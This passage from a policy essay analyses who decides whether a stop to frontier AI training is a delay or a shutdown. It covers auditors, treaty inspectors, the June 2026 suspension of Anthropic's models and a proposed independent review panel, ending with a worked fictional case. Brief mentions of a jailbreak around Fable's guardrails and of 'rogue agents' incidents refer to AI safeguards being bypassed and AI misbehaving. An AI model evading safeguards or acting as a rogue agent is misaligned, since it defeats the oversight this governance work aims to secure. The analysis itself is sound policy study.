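Each company promises to monitor its models and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and must ensure the company fixes any problems.

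None of these commitments mentions a pause. An auditor could perhaps treat a pause as one of the company's controls and report that it wasn't working as intended because most of the work had continued. This would work better for a pause in name only than for a shutdown presented as a pause, because a project that never restarts does not look like a failure of monitoring, and an auditor looking for unsafe systems might count it as a success.

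The board committee has more authority than the auditor because it has to make sure problems are fixed, and it could reasonably insist that a run stay paused until they are. But the accord does not require the committee to publish its findings, and its members are directors of the company whose pause they would be judging. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about identical pauses at two companies, and nobody would have to reconcile them.

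| Who might decide | What they can see | What they can order | What they might gain from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Secretary of Homeland Security (proposed) | Documents, testimony and the company's sites | Any proportionate stop, with no end date | "Suspension" sounds more proportionate |
| British Secretary of State (rejected proposal) | Depends on the regulations | Shutdown of data centres or AI systems | A milder word is easier to defend in Parliament |
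| European Commission | Documents and the model itself | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, but no stop to training | Little, since the procedure is the same |
| Company executives | Everything | Any voluntary stop, and its end | A reputation for caution, or calmer investors |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | Whatever the directors demand | A halt to a release | Protection for the company they oversee |
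| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not model architecture | Nothing | Good relations, and so future access |
| Auditor under the accord | Whatever the company agrees to show | Nothing | Possibly another engagement |

### Inspectors under a treaty

An international pause would need inspectors, because no government would trust another's word that its training had stopped. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who proposed the Compute Pause Button, divide the work into governance, enforcement and verification. Governance sets the rules, such as how much computing a developer may use. Enforcement makes developers follow the rules, through chip licences or fines. Verification checks afterwards whether they complied, using supply-chain audits and records of what the chips did. They compare this to taxation, where a tax code defines income, employers withhold the tax, and auditors look for evasion.

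An inspector could establish that a cluster had been idle for eight months, but whether that still counted as a pause would depend on the treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues make the general point that without clear rules, verification has no benchmark for non-compliance. If a treaty "temporarily" banned training above a threshold, inspectors could check whether training had exceeded the threshold, but they would have no standard for judging whether the ban was still temporary.

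Whoever sets that threshold would have more control over the length of the pause than the inspectors would. The paper suggests that a panel of experts could revise the threshold regularly, mainly to keep up with better algorithms. Such a panel could extend a pause by lowering the threshold every year. It could also end one without announcing it, by raising the threshold above anything developers wanted to train.

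Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar dispute over what a suspension covered. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment and reprocessing "as defined by the IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency was supposed to define the suspension as well as check it. Iran still went on making centrifuge parts for a time. In 2004 it also produced some of the gas that centrifuges enrich, and argued that this was not enrichment. The agency's director general reported that producing the gas did not match the agency's understanding of the suspension, but he could not order Iran to stop because the suspension was voluntary. That November the governments made a new agreement that listed the suspended activities, and the inspectors could then check the list.

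The agency had no say in when the suspension would end. Iran regarded it as temporary, while the European governments wanted a lasting commitment that Iran would not make its own nuclear fuel, which they formally proposed in August 2005. Iran rejected the proposal and restarted part of the suspended work that month. The inspectors could report that the work had resumed, but they could never settle whether the two sides had agreed to a delay or a shutdown.

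The governments on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, not the agency's inspectors, decide whether a country has broken its nuclear safeguards agreement. If an AI treaty copied this, governments with their own AI companies would vote on whether a rival had really halted. A government that wanted to resume would have a reason to say its rival had paused in name only, and one that was behind might be happy for everyone's pause to last.

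## An independent body to reclassify stops: the argument and the design

The argument for an independent body has three premises. First, classifying a stop as a delay or a shutdown has consequences. Second, whoever imposes or undergoes the stop can gain by misclassifying it. Third, courts hear about the mistake too late, or see too little, to correct it. If all three are true, someone other than the parties and the courts should decide how to classify the stop.

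No AI regime has adopted such a body, so any design for one is a proposal. In the US it would need a new law, because there is no single comprehensive federal law on AI to add it to (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). Even the basic shutdown powers are unsettled. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Frazier and Lisa Klaassen call it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

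### Testing the premises on a real order

The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best test so far, because the US government ordered it. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the practical effect "a global kill switch". The department let a limited set of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

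The order supports the premise that labels matter. Formally, it only required Anthropic to get a licence before serving certain users. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department most likely used a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export control law as unprecedented. If the department had openly ordered a worldwide shutdown of two models, it would have needed another legal basis, which it may not have had.

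But the premise is weaker for the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and the EU's AI Act, which use one procedure whatever the stop is called. An independent ruling on the label would change nothing under either of them. A legislature would need someone to decide which stops count as shutdowns only if it first gave shutdowns extra safeguards, such as a hearing.

The premise about incentives is generally true, but in June both sides wanted the ban to end quickly. According to Rozenshtein, the government worried that a long ban on a frontier model could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry. A hold on a small start-up like Larch would create no such pressure, so political pressure would probably give the least help to the companies that most need protection from a hold that drags on.

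The premise about courts is the most doubtful. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says Anthropic chose to work with the government rather than challenge the controls in court. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it, so it was not afraid to sue. It may have expected negotiation to be faster. That fits the claim that courts are too slow, but an independent body with a month to rule would also have been too slow.

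In urgent cases, courts can also grant a temporary injunction within days, and judges can read secret evidence in private. Judges are worse at following a situation as it changes, and courts have no staff who check whether a developer still has its chips.

The premises therefore make a good case for a body that tracks long stops, establishes the facts and gives a fast first ruling. But they don't justify the usual conclusion that this body, rather than a court, should make the final decision.

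### Objections to the body

In an emergency, one person has to be able to decide. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and a committee that had to approve it might not have met until Monday. If a model were attacking a power grid, that delay could matter more than any later correction. One official would therefore order the stop alone, and the independent body would review it only if it lasted. A review could still interfere with the emergency response, because engineers might have to leave that work to prepare evidence. A first review after two months would interfere much less than one after two weeks.

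Capture is harder to deal with, because most people who can judge whether a training run could resume have worked for a leading developer or might like to. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR telling California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. A public body with guaranteed access would not depend on the companies' goodwill, but its members would still think about their next jobs.

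A government that dislikes the body can also leave it without members. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022, and about 3,800 cases piled up. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep dismissed members of that board and of the National Labor Relations Board out of office while they challenged their removal. The law should send cases straight to a court whenever the body cannot hear them. But a president who can empty the body has little to fear from it, so federal judges with life tenure offer more protection against such a president than any new agency would.

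Secrecy could leave the body with nothing to examine. Reports of the June order differ on what Anthropic knew. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, wrote on 1 July that nobody had yet told the company why it had faced the restrictions. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the government had given a reason: a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, had found a way around Fable's guardrails. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic knew about the jailbreak but had never seen the government's assessment of it.

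The facts that separate a delay from a shutdown are mostly less sensitive than the danger. Officials may have to keep secret what a model can do to a power grid, but they can nearly always disclose whether they have begun their tests, how many testers they have and when they expect to finish. In the hard cases, disclosing the repair a developer must make would reveal the weakness, so the body would need to read the evidence in private.

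The body that reclassifies stops needs oversight, and so does whoever oversees it. This regress is a limited problem, because a reviewer only has to be free of the particular interest that distorts the first decision. A judge hearing an appeal, for example, gains nothing from calling a hold temporary. Limiting the body's powers also helps. If it can classify stops but never impose one, fewer people will try to capture it. Each extra layer of review takes time, which a developer on hold may not have.

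The best objection to the body is that a clear statute would make it unnecessary. The statute could make every hold lapse after 30 days, let officials renew it twice, and require the full shutdown procedure for any longer stop. Nobody would then have to judge whether a hold was really a shutdown, because any stop longer than 90 days would be treated as one. Calder, the invented developer whose evaluator never started its tests, would have had its hearing about 110 days before it lost its chips. The rule would cost almost nothing to run, and any legislature should begin with it.

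An expiry date would still leave gaps. An official could let a hold lapse and issue a new one for a slightly different reason. A developer could answer questions slowly until the hold expired, then publish the weights of a dangerous model. An expiry date also would not affect a company that announces a pause but keeps working, because there would be no order to expire.

These gaps might produce only a handful of cases a year, too few for a large agency. *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) estimates that a proposed state AI commission, which would have far more to do than this body, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. A few permanent investigators and a panel of part-time members would be a better fit.

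### Distrust from both directions

Some critics think the government should not have a shutdown power, even with review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the AI Kill Switch Act is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a cyberattack. He also thinks any mandatory switch for a communications technology threatens free speech. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of that fear and partly because central control would have created a single point of failure.

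For critics like Thierer, an independent reviewer could make matters worse. Legislators who would reject an unchecked power may accept one that a panel of experts reviews, and the panel may then defer whenever an official mentions national security. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, cites encryption as a precedent. The US government classified it as a weapon in the 1970s and tried for decades to keep strong encryption from civilians.

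However, the June order shows that the government can already switch off a model without a kill switch law. Rejecting H.R. 9917 would leave it able to do so, with no review designed for such orders. Critics who fear misuse also had some evidence. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, reads the same events more mildly, as a legitimate or misguided response to a security problem, but not a deliberate kill switch against America's allies. A reviewer who looked at how long the order lasted and what officials did in the meantime would not have to decide which account of the motive is right.

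People who want AI development restrained have the opposite concern. A company as large as OpenAI can afford to contest every hold, and an agency with a small legal department might respond by ordering fewer holds, lifting them early or setting easier end conditions. Frazier cites a poll, taken after the summer's incidents with rogue agents, in which half of US adults said AI development should be paused. Voters who won a pause and then saw a panel undo it could fairly complain that the panel was unelected.

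This is a serious objection to a body that can restart work, but it is much weaker if a successful challenge usually leads to a hearing. A developer that proves its hold is really a shutdown gets the shutdown procedure, which may end in a lawful, permanent shutdown, so a developer with a weak case might prefer to keep waiting. The body could also find that a company's voluntary pause was a pause in name only, which would strengthen restraint.

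### How sure the body should be

The body will rarely be certain, so it needs a rule for acting on a probability. Let *p* be the probability that a stop called a delay is really a shutdown, or will become one if nothing changes. Let *D* be the harm from reclassifying a true delay, and *S* the harm from leaving a shutdown classified as a delay.

Reclassifying has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*, since it is a mistake only when the stop is a true delay. Leaving the stop alone has an expected cost of *p* × *S*. Reclassifying is therefore better when *p* × *S* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which rearranges to

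*p* > *D*/(*D* + *S*).

If missing a shutdown is four times as bad as wrongly reclassifying a delay, the body should reclassify a stop when the probability that it is really a shutdown is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. It should then reclassify some stops that it believes are probably genuine delays. Civil courts that ask whether a claim is more likely true than not in effect set the bar at 50%, which makes sense if the two possible mistakes are equally bad.

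The June dispute shows how much people can disagree about these harms. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak gave users an operable "cyber weapon". Anthropic said the jailbreak had turned up a handful of minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could find. If Sacks was right, cutting a true delay short could have been disastrous and *D* is very large, whereas *D* is close to zero if Anthropic was right.

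They could disagree about *S* as well. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, wrote that the June stop hurt cyber defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground. That stop lasted 18 days, and a permanent one would do more harm, including to customers. Somebody who expects the next model to be dangerous would put *S* much lower and might even count the lost months as a benefit.

None of these people gave numbers, so the ratios below only illustrate their positions, assuming that reclassifying a stop would switch the model back on.

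| Position | Assumed costs | Bar for reclassifying |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak was a cyber weapon | *D* is 19 times *S* | 95% |
| The two mistakes are equally bad | *D* equals *S* | 50% |
| Lost defences and lost ground to China matter more | *S* is 4 times *D* | 20% |
| The jailbreak was trivial | *S* is 19 times *D* | 5% |

People at the two ends of the table would disagree about almost every case even if they agreed on *p*, so more investigation would not resolve their disagreement. The legislature should write the ratio into the statute, because otherwise whoever appoints the members will in effect choose it.

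Much of the disagreement disappears if reclassifying a stop leads only to a hearing and the model stays off in the meantime. A mistaken reclassification then wastes some lawyers' fees and officials' time. *D* is therefore small even for someone who believes in the cyber weapon, and both camps might accept a bar of 20%.

However, the formula is a poor guide to lifting a stop. A body could be certain that a hold had become a shutdown without knowing whether the model was safe. Whether to lift the stop depends on the remaining danger, which would require a separate finding by the body.

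*S* can also be smaller than it first appears, because some disguised shutdowns would have been upheld under the full procedure. In those cases the developer lost a hearing but would have lost the project anyway. Suppose *S* is four times *D* when every disguised shutdown destroys a project that should have continued. If three-quarters of them would have been upheld after a hearing, and the hearing itself is worth little, *S* falls to the same size as *D* and the bar rises from 20% to 50%. Anyone who values a fair hearing for its own sake would put the bar between those two figures.

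### A proposed design

Existing proposals contain parts of a design, but use them for other purposes. The California Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed ballot measure for an independent seven-member commission that could issue emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delay a company's plans to expand its AI capabilities. Because that commission would impose stops, it would be judging its own work if it also classified them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed private verifiers would assess the largest developers' safety frameworks rather than classify stops.

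The body should be national. An international one would be better placed to classify a pause between rival states, but it would be hard to set up. The Internet Governance Project promoted a neutral organisation for tracing cyberattacks to their source, and found that the hard part was getting rival states to commit to it. A single US state could set up its own body sooner than Congress could, but federal law might block it. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding obligations for developers on audits and incident reporting. A later outline from one of its sponsors would let states keep rules that give the public more protection.

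Five part-time members would be enough, each serving a single six-year term, with the terms ending in different years. The president could choose one member, each party's leaders in Congress could choose one, and the chief judge of a federal appeals court could choose the other two. At least two members should have run large training jobs themselves. None should hold shares in a developer, or work for one within two years of leaving the body.

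Developers should pay for the body through a levy that does not depend on how many cases it hears or how it decides them. The Californian ballot measure would charge companies up to 0.5% of their revenue from the state and let the state lend the commission up to $10 million to get started. A much smaller levy would support a five-member panel. The law should fix the rate for several years, because a legislature that votes on the budget every year can cut it in response to a ruling it dislikes.

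Both the developer under an order and the authority that issued it should be able to bring a case. The authority may want to know early whether it needs a fuller procedure. For voluntary pauses, the company's employees and outside evaluators should be able to bring a case. Rivals could send evidence but not bring a case, because they would gain from the disruption whichever way the ruling went.

Review should also start automatically once a project has spent 60 days on hold in total. Every order about the same project would count toward the total, so a new order could not restart the count. This matters because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may never complain. Anthropic preferred to negotiate, and a smaller company would have even more reason to. A developer about to lose something it cannot replace, such as its cluster, could ask for an earlier review. It would have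 to give 30 days' notice, so that it could not create an emergency by quietly letting a contract lapse.

The burden of proof should change at the same point. In the first 60 days, the developer would have to show that the hold was really a shutdown. After that, the authority would have to show that it was still a delay, by producing a test schedule, a record of work done and a realistic date. The developer would still have to prove that it could resume, since it has the staff list and the cloud contracts.

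The panel would have 14 days to rule. The deadline could be extended once, by a week, but never paused. Under H.R. 9917 the Secretary's silence counts as a refusal, but if the panel does not rule in time, the case should move to the full shutdown procedure. The model would remain off, so an overworked panel could not release a dangerous system by missing a deadline.

The panel's investigators would need to see everything the authority and the developer have, including the test results, the saved weights and the chip contracts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a similar rule in recommendations the state government published on 16 November. Licensed verifiers would give regulators unredacted findings. Where the authority's evidence is secret, a lawyer with a security clearance could challenge it on the developer's behalf without showing it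 to the developer. Britain already uses such lawyers in some immigration and terrorism cases. They find the work difficult because they can hardly discuss the case with their clients after reading the secret evidence.

The stop should stay in force during the review. H.R. 9917 takes this approach, while the Californian recommendations would let a developer ask a court for a temporary injunction. For a system that might cause a catastrophe, waiting two more weeks is usually the smaller risk. But the law should also make sure the developer can still resume after the review, by requiring the authority to pay the rent on the developer's chips if the developer would otherwise lose them. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour per chip, a cluster of 4,000 chips costs $240,000 a day, or about $3.4 million for the whole review. That is a lot to spend on a panel case, but it is small compared with the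 cost of accidentally destroying a company.

| Remedy | What happens to the work | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Set an end condition | It stays stopped until a stated test or date | The authority has never said what would end the hold |
| Require the full shutdown procedure | It stays stopped during the hearing | *p* is above the statutory bar, for example 20% |
| Lift the stop | It may resume | The panel separately finds that the danger has gone |
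| Declare a pause nominal | It continues, but the company must correct its announcement | Most of the work named in the announcement probably went on |

The Californian recommendations would have officials rescind a shutdown order once the imminent danger has passed. That is a sound end condition, but if the officials who issued the order also decide when the danger has passed, they can prolong the order by being cautious. The panel is supposed to solve this problem.

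### One order from issue to ruling

Ashby, a fictional developer, is training a model on 4,000 rented chips when a government test shows that the model can plan attacks on water treatment plants. The national AI authority orders a 30-day hold on the training run. Under the order, the hold will end when Ashby has repaired the model and the authority has tested the repair. Ashby saves the weights, stops the run and submits a repair on day 12.

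On day 30 the authority reasonably renews the hold because it has to build a new test. On day 41 Ashby warns the panel that its cloud contract ends on day 95 and that Ashby must decide by day 80 whether to extend the contract. On day 60 the authority renews the hold again, and the review starts automatically. The panel has until day 74 to finish the review, six days before Ashby's deadline.

The investigators find that Ashby still has its chips and 31 of the 34 people who worked on the run. They also find that the authority's new test has been ready since day 45, but nobody has run it because the ministry asked the authority to wait for a policy on all models of this kind. No one can say when the policy will be finished. A security-cleared lawyer for Ashby reads the secret file and argues that the attack plans copied published research, but the panel's technical members disagree.

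The panel then estimates *p*. In this invented country, one in five holds that reached 60 days never ended in a restart, so the panel starts at 20%. It judges that an authority would leave a finished test unused, with no date for running it, in about 60% of disguised shutdowns and 15% of true delays. Out of 100 holds like this one, 12 would be disguised shutdowns with an unused test (60% of 20), and 12 would be true delays with one (15% of 80). Half of the holds with an unused test would be disguised shutdowns, so the panel raises *p* from 20% to 50%.

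One member dissents. She thinks the past cases are misleading because most involved companies that were failing anyway, so she starts from 5%. The same evidence raises her estimate to about 17%, just below the threshold. A real panel would have this argument constantly in its first years, when it had few past cases to count.

The majority's estimate exceeds the statute's 20% threshold, so it reclassifies the hold on day 74. The authority has 21 days to run the test and act on the result, or it must begin the full shutdown procedure, with notice, written reasons and a hearing. The panel refuses to lift the hold because the secret file contains good reason to think the repair might not work. It also orders the authority to pay for Ashby's chips for up to 30 days after the contract ends, at up to $7.2 million. If the legislature had treated the two mistakes as equally serious, the threshold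 would have been 50%, the majority's estimate would not have exceeded it, and the panel could only have set an end date for the test.

The authority runs the test on day 81. The repaired model fails one of the test's six parts, so Ashby remains on hold, but Ashby now knows what it has to fix and still has the chips to do it.
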